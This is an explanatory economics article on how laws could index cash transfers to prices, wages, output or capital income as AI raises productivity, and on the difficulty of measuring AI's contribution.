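# Designing income transfers that rise with AI-driven productivity

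## What an indexed transfer is and why AI changes the choice of index

An indexed transfer is a cash payment that a government makes to individuals and adjusts automatically in line with a published statistic. Economists call this adjustment indexation. State pensions are the most familiar case. A retired American's Social Security payment, for example, goes up with consumer prices each year without a vote in Congress.

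A government could use the same device to share the gains from artificial intelligence. If AI makes the economy much more productive, a payment written into law now would grow with it, whoever holds office later. The law would have to tie the payment to a statistic. American pay grew roughly in line with output for decades after the Second World War, so average wages seem a natural choice, but AI could weaken that link. A payment tied to wages would then miss much of the growth it was supposed to share.

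### The parts of a transfer rule

A transfer rule is the legal formula that sets who receives a payment, how large it is and how it changes each year. Whoever drafts one has to settle five things:

- the base amount, which is the payment in the first year;
- the reference variable, which is the statistic the payment follows;
- the adjustment date, when each new amount takes effect;
- the lag between the period that the statistic describes and the adjustment date;
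- the eligible population, such as all adult residents or everyone over 65.

The lag exists because statistics come out late and agencies then revise them, sometimes by a lot. For example, Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026) reports that on December 8 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of third-quarter productivity growth from an annual rate of 3.6 percent to 4.9 percent. The eligible population matters mostly for cost. The index changes the payment per person, but the total cost also depends on the number of recipients, so a pension that only keeps up with prices can still cost more every year in an aging country.

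The basic formula is short:

payment this year = base amount × (index now ÷ index in the base year)

Suppose a law sets a payment of $500 a month for 2026 and adjusts it every January in proportion to output per hour in the US business sector, measured in the previous year's second quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) lists the index of output per hour at 117.7 for the second quarter of 2025 and 120.2 for the second quarter of 2026. The payment from January 2027 is then $500 × 120.2 ÷ 117.7, or $510.62.

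Output per hour is a real quantity, with price changes already taken out, so indexing to it alone does not adjust the payment for inflation. In this example, consumer prices rose by roughly 3.7 percent over the same year, so the recipient's $510.62 buys less than $500 did a year before. A drafter who wants the payment's purchasing power to grow with productivity must also multiply by a price index, which brings the payment to about $530. An index of average wages in current dollars already includes inflation and needs no such correction.

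### Productivity, the labor share and the wage identity

Labor productivity is output per hour worked, adjusted for price changes. It rises when workers get better tools, when firms install more machinery or manage it better, and also when a firm with idle capacity gets busy again. Total factor productivity (TFP) is narrower: it is the part of output growth that more labor and more capital do not explain. The usual way to connect them is

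labor productivity growth ≈ TFP growth + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour worked)

A company raises labor productivity through the capital term when it buys more servers of the same kind, and through TFP when it gets more out of the servers and staff it already has. Higher TFP also tends to attract investment, so its eventual effect is larger than its direct one. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers a case in which AI adds half a percentage point a year to TFP growth in US nonfarm business, which is about three quarters of the economy. The direct effect is 0.38 points of extra GDP growth a year, which would compound to about 12 percent over thirty years. With the additional investment included, GDP ends up 16 percent higher.

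The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. It links productivity to pay, and the link is a matter of arithmetic. Start from the definition:

labor share = (hourly pay × hours worked) ÷ (price of output × real output)

Rearranging gives

hourly pay ÷ price of output = labor share × (real output ÷ hours worked)

The term in the last bracket is labor productivity. When one quantity is the product of two others, its growth rate is roughly the sum of theirs, so pay measured against output prices grows at the rate of productivity plus the rate of the labor share. But workers spend their pay on consumer goods, and the economy's output also includes things like machine tools and office buildings, whose prices can move differently. Correcting for that gives the full version:

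real wage growth ≈ productivity growth + growth in the labor share + (output price inflation − consumer price inflation)

"Growth in the labor share" here means its percentage change. A fall from 50 to 49 percent of income is a change of −2 percent, enough to cancel a good year's productivity growth.

The identity holds in any economy and under any theory of wages. It does not identify causes, but it is very useful for seeing where a gain has gone. The Bureau's release has the data needed to apply it to the US business sector. It lists unit labor costs (pay per unit of output), and the change in those costs relative to output prices is the change in the labor share.

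| Percent change | 2025 over 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 over a year earlier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labor productivity | +2.2 | +2.1 |
| Labor share (calculated) | −0.2 | −3.2 |
| Output prices relative to consumer prices (calculated) | −0.3 | +1.0 |
| Real hourly compensation | +1.7 | −0.2 |

(The columns add up to within a tenth of a point, because of rounding.)

Productivity grew at almost the same rate in both periods, but real hourly pay rose by 1.7 percent in one and fell slightly in the other, the year to mid-2026. The drop in the labor share more than accounts for the difference. A payment tied to wages would have lost purchasing power over that year, while output per hour rose by 2 percent. This isn't enough to establish a trend, because the 2026 figures are preliminary and output prices rose at an annual rate of 7.1 percent in the second quarter, which lowers the measured labor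 share until pay catches up, if it does.

### The latest US figures

Nonfarm business productivity in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Reuters, after the December revision. The figure before the revision, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was slightly lower. Both are close to the Bureau's long-run average of 2.1 percent a year since 1947. Productivity grew at that same rate from the end of 2019 to mid-2026, after growing more slowly, at 1.5 percent a year, from 2007 to 2019.

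Employee compensation was 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. Gross domestic income is everything that people and firms earn from production, and in principle it equals GDP. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) notes that 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employee compensation is less than half of gross domestic income.

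The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* uses a different series. It covers only nonfarm business, which leaves out government and nonprofit institutions, and it adds an estimate of what the self-employed earn from their own labor. The 49.6 percent figure counts employees only, across the whole economy. Both measures are at record lows, but they are not interchangeable, and a law that refers to "the labor share" without naming the series is likely to be challenged in court.

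The productivity and compensation figures do not by themselves isolate AI's effect. The labor share began falling long before current AI systems existed. In a November speech, the Federal Reserve's Barr said the share was between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). Since 2010 it has mostly stayed between 54 and 57 percent (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, holds that the surprising productivity gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, 2026).

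Third-quarter productivity was revised up because GDP was, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) attributes the higher GDP figure mainly to investment and consumer spending. A new data center counts as output while it is being built, whether or not anybody later does useful work with it. Whether statisticians can isolate AI's contribution at all is a separate measurement problem.

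### Why AI could push the labor share down

The case for expecting a further fall rests on whether AI helps people work or replaces them. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, set this out in a simple model. Production needs physical capital, which includes computers and robots, and it needs cognitive work to direct that capital. People can supply the cognitive work, and so can AI. Write H for the human part and S for the total. Of the income that goes to cognitive work, people receive the fraction

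β × (H ÷ S)^ω

where β is a fixed weight and ω describes how easily AI can stand in for a person. Now let AI grow much faster than human work does. If ω is negative, AI is a tool that achieves little without someone to use it. Human work remains the bottleneck, total cognitive work cannot run far ahead of it, and people end up with nearly all of the income from cognitive work. If ω is positive, AI can do every essential task unaided. Total cognitive work then grows without limit relative to the human part, H ÷ S shrinks toward zero, and the fraction of income that people receive shrinks with it.

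Growiec and colleagues expect the economy to move from the tool case to the replacement case, with a period in between when AI has fully automated some essential tasks but others still need a person. By the end of that transition, wages would no longer be most people's main source of income. They favor paying people out of capital income, for instance through a basic income indexed to it. Their model deliberately leaves market power and household preferences unspecified and gives no dates, and they concede that AI's economic impact outside a few narrow uses has so far been disappointing. The model is therefore useful for showing what the labor share depends on, but much less useful for forecasting it.

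By the identity, real wages can keep rising while the labor share falls, as long as productivity grows faster than the share declines. Suppose that over some decades output per hour doubles, the labor share drops from 50 percent to 30 percent, and output and consumer prices move together. Real hourly pay is then 2 × 30/50 = 1.2 times what it was, a 20 percent increase compared with a 100 percent increase in output per hour.

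### Three aims that call for different rules

In that imagined economy, a payment that starts at $1,000 a month is still $1,000 at the end, in constant dollars, if the law ties it to consumer prices. It is $1,200 if the law ties it to hourly wages and $2,000 if the law ties it to output per hour. Each index suits a different purpose, so a drafter has to decide on the purpose before choosing the index.

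Indexing a transfer to consumer prices protects its purchasing power. The recipient can buy the same things in thirty years as today, which suits a payment meant to cover a fixed set of necessities, but other people's incomes move further ahead. Price indexing also saves governments a lot of money. When Dynan and colleagues add half a percentage point to annual TFP growth, federal debt after thirty years is lower by 39 percent of GDP. Of those 39 points, 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy, in part because benefits do not keep pace with other people's incomes. They suspect that some of the saving would not materialize, since policymakers have usually raised spending outside the largest benefit programs roughly in step with GDP.

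Keeping recipients level with workers requires a wage index, and the drafter also has to choose which workers' wages to use. In one scenario from the same paper, all of the additional income goes to the top fifth of the population. Average pay rises, and so does a payment tied to it, although most workers have had no raise from AI. If the labor share falls, a wage-indexed payment still keeps recipients level with workers, but both groups fall behind the owners of capital.

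Giving everyone a share of total growth calls for a broader index, such as national output, national income or the earnings of capital. Output per hour, used in the example above, only approximates total growth. If AI also displaces some workers and hours worked per person fall by 10 percent, output per person rises by 80 percent rather than 100, so a payment tied to output per hour would take a growing share of total output. A payment tied to output also falls in a recession unless the law prevents it, a risk that recipients of a price-indexed payment mostly do not face.

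As long as the labor share held steady, wages and output per hour rose together, so one index could keep transfers in line with both workers' pay and total growth. Social Security has this assumption built in. New retirees' initial benefits follow wages, and after retirement the payments follow prices. Dynan and colleagues describe the initial benefits as rising one-for-one with productivity, which is correct if the labor share is constant. In their most disruptive scenario, total factor productivity grows a full percentage point a year faster and all the additional income goes to owners of capital. The initial benefits would then include none of the gain from AI, and neither would the price-indexed increases after retirement.

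## Choosing what the payment follows: prices, wages, output or capital income

When output grows quickly and the labor share falls, the choice of reference variable makes a big difference to the payment within a few years. In a hypothetical economy, output per person starts at 100 and grows by 6 percent a year for five years, to 133.8, while the labor share falls from 60 to 50 percent and the capital share rises from 40 to 50 percent. Prices, employment and working hours stay constant. These assumptions are extreme (the US labor share took about 25 years to fall by a similar amount), but they keep the arithmetic simple.

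The government starts by paying everyone 10 a year, a tenth of output per person. Over five years, wages per person rise 11.5 percent, from 60 to 66.9, and capital income per person rises 67 percent, from 40 to 66.9. The payment is then as follows.

| The payment follows | Payment after five years | Percent of output per person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer prices | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| Average wages | 11.2 | 8.3 |
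| Output per person | 13.4 | 10.0 |
| Labor productivity | 13.4 | 10.0 |
| Capital income | 16.7 | 12.5 |

The last column depends on the income shares. Relative to output, a wage-indexed payment shrinks in proportion to labor's share (10 × 50/60 = 8.3), and a payment indexed to capital income grows in proportion to capital's share (10 × 50/40 = 12.5).

### Consumer prices

Indexing a payment to prices is meant to keep its purchasing power constant. India's Economic Survey for 2016–17, an official report that considered a national basic income, recommended this. In a passage reprinted in Governance Now's *Universal Basic Income*, the survey also called for a politically neutral way of revising the amount, because politics could otherwise decide it each time.

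India's national old-age pension lost purchasing power because it was not indexed to prices. It paid 200 rupees a month in 2006 and the same amount over a decade later, as Ghatak and Muralidharan note in *An Inclusive Growth Dividend*. In 2018 a group of economists including Ghatak wrote to the finance minister to ask for an increase.

Indexing the payment to prices gives recipients no part of the growth. In the example, the payment falls from 10 percent of output per person to 7.5 percent in five years. If growth continued at 6 percent for thirty years, it would fall to 1.7 percent. Even at an ordinary growth rate of 2 percent, it would fall to 5.5 percent over the same period.

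### Average wages

Wage indexing, used mainly in pension systems, keeps benefits growing in line with workers' pay. Ghatak and Muralidharan cite the wage link in US Social Security as a precedent for tying a payment to GDP, although wages would grow more slowly than GDP if the labor share fell. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) derives a proportional link between wage-indexed transfers and the labor share. In its benchmark scenario, benefits that follow prices or wages grow by at most 2.8 percent while value added grows by 12.6 percent.

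An index of average wages can also rise when AI displaces people, because it covers only those who still have a wage. Suppose that in the example a tenth of all working hours disappear, while output and total wages are the same as before. The wage bill of 66.9 is now spread over fewer hours, so the average hourly wage is up by 24 percent instead of 11.5 percent, and the payment rises to 12.4. If low-paid jobs go first, the average rises further. The higher payment helps people who have just lost their jobs, but drafters should know that layoffs can cause it. An index of total wages per resident doesn't rise because of layoffs.

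### Output per person and the universal basic share

The best-known proposal for tying a payment to output comes from Debraj Ray, an economist at New York University. Ray published it in September 2016 on Ideas for India, an economic policy website, and a joint article with Karl Ove Moene of the University of Oslo followed a day later. They call it the universal basic share. The state commits a fixed fraction of national income and divides it equally:

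payment per person = fixed fraction × national income ÷ number of recipients

An output-share rule sets total payments at a fixed percentage of national output or income. The rule measures these in current money, so payments rise with both inflation and real growth and need no separate index. If a legislature extends eligibility to more people, each person gets less, whereas under a per-person index the total cost would go up.

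Ray and Moene told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that they would set aside 10 to 12 percent of gross national income. They estimated that this would give each person roughly a poverty-line income in India and about 90,000 kroner in Norway. The payment would grow with national income, so people would not have to fight for increases. Automation was part of the argument from the start. "Those who own the robots rule the world," they said, and they described the share as a way of giving ordinary people ownership rights in the robots.

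A payment set at a tenth of national income counts wages and profits alike, so it doesn't rise when income moves from wages to profits. In the example, capital income per person rises by 26.9 and the payment rises by 3.4. The payment does insure recipients against the shift, since it grows at the same rate however the gains are divided.

Ray and Moene also expect the share to improve politics, because everyone would gain from a larger national income and voters would therefore support useful investment and a broader tax base. They noted that only 3 percent of India's population completed a tax return and 1 percent paid tax. One person would gain almost nothing from registering a business or declaring income, because the extra money would be divided among more than a billion people, so the effect would have to come through voting and organized pressure. This is plausible, but they offered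 no evidence for it in the interview.

The right fraction is hard to determine. The Basic Income Earth Network reported in 2016 that Ray and Moene recommended 12 percent of India's GDP, which would give each adult approximately the poverty line. Using poverty lines from a 2014 committee report, Ray later calculated in *Lectures on Economic Inequality* that paying 13,000 rupees a year to each of 1.4 billion people would cost 8 percent of GDP. The estimates differ partly because the economy had grown, both in real terms and through inflation. A drafter can choose the fraction so that the first payment matches the poverty line, but later payments will follow national income regardless of how the poverty line changes.

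Ray's lectures also credit the share with insulating the government's budget from shocks to GDP. When output falls, the government owes less, but this shifts the loss to recipients, some of whom have also lost their jobs.

Ray had "no clue" whether the political will existed, according to BIEN, but hoped that starting with a small fraction would make the idea more acceptable. Ghatak and Muralidharan proposed such a start. Their inclusive growth dividend would pay every citizen 1 percent of GDP per person in monthly installments, about 120 rupees a month at 2018–19 GDP. The state would deposit the money in citizens' bank accounts, with children's amounts going to their mothers. They kept the dividend low because India collected only about 18 percent of GDP in taxes, and the larger basic incomes under discussion, costing 3.5 to 11 percent of GDP, would have required the government to cut existing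 programs or raise taxes substantially.

By their estimate, 120 rupees would add 16 percent to the spending of the poorest twentieth of rural households and 1 percent to that of the richest twentieth of urban households. Abhijit Banerjee of MIT, who discussed the paper at the India Policy Forum, liked the idea but found the amount too small. He said it would provide almost no insurance against a bad harvest or an operation, and was about a quarter of the smallest payment in comparable Latin American programs. Arvind Subramanian, a former chief economic adviser to the government, objected on political grounds that recipients have to notice the money. The state of Telangana had limited a payment to farmers, which allowed it to pay each of them more, and Subramanian thought the scheme had helped the state's government win an election.

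Indexing to output does little to address these objections. The 120 rupees were 8.9 percent of the rural poverty line. If real GDP per person grew by 6 percent a year, the dividend would take more than 40 years to reach that line. Ray and Moene's version would start at the poverty line. For anyone receiving the payment in the next decade or two, the base amount matters far more than the index.

### Labor productivity

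In the table, a payment that follows labor productivity (output per hour) is the same as one that follows output per person because hours are constant. If hours fell by a tenth while output still reached 133.8, the payment that follows labor productivity would end at 14.9, or 11.1 percent of output per person.

Some drafters may want a payment tied to productivity, or output per hour, because it rises faster as hours fall. That suits a payment meant to compensate people for work that AI has taken over. But the extra cost comes just when the government collects less tax on wages. And if more people take jobs while productivity is flat, output per person rises but the payment doesn't, although the country is richer. Productivity makes more sense as a guide for hourly pay, because both are amounts per hour, and in practice it is used mostly in wage setting.

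### Capital income and the capital stock

Two arguments for tying the payment to capital income are based on ownership. In *A Tax on Robots*, Varoufakis (2024), a former Greek finance minister, argues that taxpayers and users helped build the technology from which the large technology companies profit. He would require the companies to issue new shares to a public trust that pays all citizens an equal dividend. Ray suggests a similar national fund in lectures, reasoning that everyone would need to hold some capital if labor's share of income went to zero.

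Growiec and colleagues work through the indexing question more formally. They begin with an accounting equation: the country's disposable income is after-tax income from capital, human work and AI services, plus the basic income. A basic income fixed in money terms would soon become irrelevant in a growing economy, so they consider two that grow. In one, the law sets the basic income at a fraction u of total disposable income. Substituting this into the equation and solving gives

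disposable income = after-tax income from all sources ÷ (1 − u)

If the basic income is set at 10 percent of disposable income (u = 10 percent), every 100 of after-tax income supports 111 of disposable income. For the country as a whole, this is equivalent to a cut in the tax on every source of income. A 30 percent tax, for example, has a net rate of about 22 percent, because 0.7 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.78. If the law instead sets the basic income at a fraction of the capital stock, only the net tax on capital falls. When capital earns 10 percent, a 30 percent tax takes 3 points of that return. A basic income equal to 1 percent of the capital stock gives back 1 point, which lowers the net tax on capital to 20 percent.

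These net rates apply to the country as a whole. An individual owner of capital still pays the full tax and receives the same basic income as everyone else. The calculation assumes that no new tax pays for the basic income.

Growiec and colleagues measure inequality by the variance of incomes, which doesn't change when everyone receives the same amount. All the redistribution in their results therefore comes from the tax, and the index serves to keep the payment in step with tax revenue. In the worked example, a 25 percent tax on capital income raises 10 per person in the first year, exactly enough for the payment, and 16.7 after five years. If the payment follows output, 3.3 of that is left over, which a government could use to cut the tax. If the payment follows wages, 5.6 is left over. Growiec and colleagues conclude that a basic income funded from capital taxes has to follow total capital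 income to keep reducing inequality in the long run. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) has the same link in its budget equation. When the government captures a constant fraction of capital income, the transfer it can afford, as a share of output, rises and falls with capital's share.

Their case for tying the payment to capital income is strongest in a fully automated economy, where the scarce input is physical capital such as computers and robots, and capital's share of income tends toward 100 percent. Inequality then depends only on who owns the capital and how heavily the government taxes it. If the government pays out all the revenue equally, the variance of disposable income in their formula is proportional to (1 − tax rate)², so a 50 percent tax removes three quarters of the variance. They single out two of the policies they compare as effective. One is a basic income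 that follows capital income. The other gives people shares in the capital, so the payments grow with the capital stock without needing an index.

The advantage of capital income over output as an index is limited, though, because capital's share of output can't exceed 100 percent. A payment that starts at 10 percent of output when capital's share is 40 percent can reach at most 25 percent of output. After that, capital income and output grow at the same rate. The choice between them therefore matters much more during the transition to a fully automated economy, which might last decades, than afterward.

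Capital's share of income could also fall during the transition. The economist Philip Trammell puts its historical range in developed countries at 20 to 40 percent, so a payment tied to capital income could have halved relative to output without any change in the law. In Growiec and colleagues' partly automated economy, workers move into the tasks that still need people, their pay rises, and the labor share eventually recovers. Suppose the economy in the example grows 6 percent a year for five more years and the labor share returns to 60 percent. Wages per person then rise by 61 percent, while the payment that follows capital income rises by 7 percent, from 16.7 to 17.9, and ends up equal to the payment that follows output.

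The law would also have to define capital. Growiec and colleagues treat AI software as separate from physical capital, and they expect the software's share of income to rise sharply for a while, until hardware becomes the bottleneck. A measure of all income other than pay would include that rise, but an index of earnings from machines and buildings would miss it. A payment could also be indexed to the capital stock, which can grow more slowly than the income from it. If capital per person grows in line with output in the example, a payment that follows the stock ends at 13.4, and the rest of the gain in capital income comes from a higher return on capital. Foreign ownership matters for output indexes because GDP includes profits that leave the country. In a country that imports most of its AI, a fixed share of GDP could therefore grow faster than residents' incomes. Gross national income,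 which Ray and Moene use, excludes those profits.

The model doesn't give a figure for the right tax rate or fraction. Growiec and colleagues expect enough saving to sustain growth but don't model how people decide to save, so the model can't be used to estimate how much investment a high capital tax would discourage. They also leave out land and energy, and they take no position on how much inequality is acceptable. They do discuss the risk that owners move capital abroad, and they expect owners to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than capital income. Their analysis is good evidence for matching the index to the tax that funds the payment, but weak evidence for any particular size of payment.

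### Absolute and relative need

Whether the price-indexed payment has failed if it is still 10 after five years depends on how we define need. On an absolute view, people need things like food, heating, housing and medical care. A payment that covered these at the start still covers them, and the recipient loses nothing when other people's incomes rise. On a relative view, need depends partly on how other people live, so a recipient whose payment falls from 10 percent of average income to 7.5 percent has become poorer in a way that matters.

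Some evidence supports the relative view. Ghatak and Muralidharan cite research showing that people care about their relative income and status, and a 2015 study by Haushofer, Reisinger and Shapiro that found psychological harm to people whose neighbors received cash transfers when they did not. But Ghatak and Muralidharan use this evidence to argue for paying everyone, and seeing a neighbor suddenly gain is rather different from slowly falling behind the national average.

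A better argument for the relative view than status is that some necessities are scarce, and their prices go up when other people get richer. Suppose rents rise by 30 percent and everything else becomes 15 percent cheaper, perhaps because of AI. For an average household that spends a third of its budget on rent, the cost of living is unchanged, and so is the price index. A recipient who spends 60 percent on rent faces costs that are 12 percent higher but gets no increase in the payment. Necessities also change. A person without a phone or an internet connection now has trouble applying for a job, which wasn't so in 1990. Price indexing can therefore fail to keep the recipient's standard of living constant, which is its purpose.

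Defenders of price indexing can reasonably answer that if the index doesn't fit the recipients, statisticians can build one from what recipients actually buy, and the legislature can raise the base amount when a new necessity appears. Neither step requires tying the payment to a fixed share of national income, which has no connection to need either. If a country sets the share so that the payment equals the poverty line, and real income per person then doubles, everyone receives twice the poverty line. Some of that money might do more good in hospitals or in larger payments to disabled people. Critics of price indexing can point to India's old-age pension, which the legislature had the power to raise but did not raise for more than a decade.

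This dispute matters most for recipients who have little other income. For someone with a job, the payment is a supplement, so even if it falls behind, most of their income still moves with wages. In the fully automated economy of Growiec and colleagues, most people would have little else to live on. After thirty years of 6 percent annual growth, average real income would be nearly six times its starting level, but a person who depended on a price-indexed payment could buy no more than at the start.

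A government can also serve both aims with separate payments. Ray and Moene would pay their share on top of existing welfare programs, so benefits for specific needs could follow prices while the share follows national income. Suppose 6 of the original 10 follows prices and 4 follows output per person. After five years the total is 11.4. If output then fell by 5 percent, the total would fall by 2.4 percent, and the part meant for necessities would not fall.

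## Measuring the productivity gain and AI's share of it

A payment tied to output or productivity depends on figures that statisticians build in steps. For labor productivity, they add up the economy's output at current prices, remove the effect of price changes and divide by hours worked. For total factor productivity (TFP), they also subtract the contribution of capital. AI makes every step harder, and its own contribution has no official figure because the US national accounts have no line for AI (Highfill and Samuels (2026), *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*).

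### Nominal output and foreign profits

GDP counts what people pay for, so the free version of a chatbot adds almost nothing to it directly. If a family uses one to fill in a tax return instead of paying an accountant $300, GDP falls unless the family spends the money on something else. This gap is less serious for a transfer rule than it looks, because recipients get the free service whether or not the transfer reflects it, and a government can't tax a fee that nobody paid.

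Profits booked in a country where little of the work happens are a bigger problem. In July 2016 Ireland's Central Statistics Office reported that real GDP had grown by 26.3 percent in 2015, while consumer spending had grown by about 4.5 percent and employment by about 3 percent. Multinational companies had moved intellectual property to Irish subsidiaries, so income from products made and sold elsewhere counted as Irish output. A payment of €100 tied to real GDP would have risen to €126. Under an output-share rule set at 10 percent, the government would have owed roughly €6 billion more, while its corporation tax receipts rose by a little over €2 billion.

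Using gross national income (GNI), which excludes profits that leave the country, would not have solved this. Gross national product, a nearly identical measure, rose by almost 19 percent. Profits are calculated after depreciation, so excluding them left the depreciation on the transferred intellectual property in Ireland's gross income. Some foreign-owned companies had also moved their headquarters to Ireland and kept profits there. In 2017 the statistics office began publishing modified GNI (GNI*), which subtracts both items and the depreciation on leased aircraft. For 2016, GNI* was about 69 percent of GDP.

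AI models could cause a similar jump, because a company can transfer the legal ownership of a model without moving any engineers or data centers. Coyle and Poquiz list cross-border inputs among the main gaps in measuring AI. They note that the 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for GDP, introduces AI as a distinct asset. This should make AI investment easier to see, but it won't stop companies from moving the asset. In a country with many multinationals, a measure like GNI* is a safer reference variable than GDP or ordinary GNI.

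### Price deflators

A deflator is the price index that converts output in current money into real output. Statisticians build one by comparing the price of the same product at two dates, but AI products rarely stay the same for a year. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. It also finds that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because of added AI features. If a subscription goes from $20 to $25 and the new version does twice as much, the price of a given amount of work has fallen by 37.5 percent, but a deflator that misses the improvement shows a 25 percent increase.

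How much this distorts the total depends on who buys the product. Suppose households spend 1 percent of national output on AI services, and the true price halves while the amount they spend stays the same. If the deflator shows no change, measured real GDP growth is about three quarters of a point too low. When a domestic business buys the service as an input, the same error mostly shifts measured growth from one industry to another. The supplier's output is understated, but so is the customer's use of inputs, which makes the customer look more productive than it is.

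Drafters can keep most deflator errors out of the payment. If the law multiplies real output per hour by consumer prices, any error in the output deflator stays in the payment. Multiplying by the output deflator instead cancels the error, so the payment follows output per hour in current money. An output-share rule already uses current money. But neither of these last two rules guarantees that the payment keeps up with the prices of what recipients buy.

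### Hours, capital and the J-curve

Agencies estimate hours from surveys and payroll records. If AI lets a salaried employee do forty hours of work in thirty, and the records still show forty, measured productivity doesn't change until the firm produces more or cuts hours. The mix of workers also affects measured productivity, and RAND counts improvements in labor quality as a separate part of labor productivity growth. Measured labor quality rises when firms shed inexperienced workers, so if AI eliminates entry-level jobs, output per hour can rise even if none of the remaining workers has become more productive.

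Statisticians estimate the capital stock by adding up past investment and deducting depreciation. AI chips become obsolete quickly, but how quickly is uncertain. GDP doesn't deduct depreciation, so it includes chips that firms buy just to replace old ones. Suppose output grows from 100 to 110 while depreciation rises from 16 to 22. GDP grows by 10 percent, but output net of depreciation grows from 84 to 88, which is less than 5 percent. A drafter who expects heavy investment in equipment that depreciates quickly should consider net national income as the index.

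Firms that adopt AI also invest in things that the national accounts mostly leave out, such as retraining and reorganizing work. As a result, measured productivity dips or stalls at first and later rises faster than true productivity, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. For example, a firm uses 100 hours of labor to make 100 units. It then puts 5 of those hours into redesigning its work around AI. Output falls to 95 units and measured productivity falls by 5 percent, because the redesign isn't counted as output. When the redesign is finished, all 100 hours go back into production and output reaches 112 units. Measured productivity has then risen 18 percent from its low point but 12 percent from where it started.

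*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 finance executives, who said on average that AI had raised labor productivity by 1.8 percent in 2025. Their answers about AI's effect on revenue and employment implied much smaller gains, about 0.8 percent in high-skill services such as finance and 0.4 percent in most other sectors. Baslandze and colleagues think the likely reason for the gap is that revenue arrives later, though the executives may also have been too optimistic.

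AI's gains could take a long time to appear in productivity statistics. In 1987, Robert Solow remarked that computers were everywhere except in those statistics. Highfill and Samuels count about 13 years from that remark to a consensus that information technology had contributed a lot to growth. Baily, Byrne and colleagues see encouraging signs that generative AI will raise productivity, but note that economies have historically been slow to integrate revolutionary technologies. A payment tied to measured productivity would then grow slowly at first and catch up later, too late to help someone who loses a job in the early years.

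TFP is a residual, so errors in any of these steps can end up in it. If labor productivity grows by 2.5 percent and capital contributes 1 point, TFP growth is 1.5 percent. If statisticians have undercounted AI chips and capital really contributed 1.4 points, TFP growth is 1.1 percent. Labor productivity growth is 2.5 percent either way. This makes TFP a poor choice for a legal formula, even though most forecasts of AI's effect use it.

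### Estimating AI's contribution

AI's contribution is the difference between actual output and what output would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. Subtracting AI companies and their data centers from actual output isn't enough, because without AI the same money and engineers would have gone to other projects. Dynan and colleagues cite research by Charles Jones showing that output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years, even though major technologies arrived only occasionally. Perhaps each one offset the fading effect of earlier ones. If AI does the same, its contribution could be large even if growth never speeds up.

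Task-based estimates build the comparison from assumptions about individual tasks:

TFP gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × fraction of them for which firms use it × average cost saving × labor share

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs economists have used in this formula. The most recent come from Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic.

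| | Acemoglu (2024) | Aghion and Bunel (2024) | Korinek and colleagues: modest / substantial / extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks affected | 20% | 60% | 20% / 30% / 50% |
| Fraction for which firms use AI | 23% | 50% | 20% / 40% / 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 0.30 / 0.45 / 0.80 (logarithms) |
| Labor share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% |
| Total TFP gain | 0.66% in ten years | 6.8% in ten years | 0.7% / 3.1% / 13.4% in six years |
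| Points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 / 0.51 / 2.10 |

(A logarithmic saving of 0.30 is a cost reduction of about 26 percent.)

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's first three inputs are 3, 2.2 and 1.5 times as large as those of Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. None of these differences is outlandish, but together they multiply the result by about ten. Acemoglu's figure is now mainly of historical interest, because his estimate of the cost saving came from early experiments with generative AI.

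Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, in which GDP in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. These gains are larger than the TFP gains because the model also includes additional investment. They also surveyed 10,980 US adults, and the median answers about AI's abilities and use led to a result close to the substantial scenario. The survey measures what the public expects and is not much evidence about what will happen.

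The official US forecast is near the low end. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026), which prepares budget projections for Congress, expects productivity to grow faster as more people use generative AI. The CBO adds 0.1 percentage point a year to total factor productivity growth in nonfarm business over the coming decade, according to Dynan and colleagues, and has not published a figure for later years. Fortune (2026) reports the CBO's estimate that output in 2036 will be 1 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director and one of Dynan's coauthors, said he would assume a bigger boost but added, "I don't think anybody can know" (Columbia Gorge News).

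Growth accounting starts from investment instead of tasks. It applies the capital term in the formula for labor productivity growth to AI capital alone. If AI chips and data centers earned 1 percent of national income and their stock per hour worked grew by 50 percent a year, they would add about half a percentage point to annual labor productivity growth. Economists used this method for earlier information technology, and Highfill and Samuels report a consensus that producing and investing in that technology accounted for over a quarter of US growth in the mid-1990s and early 2000s.

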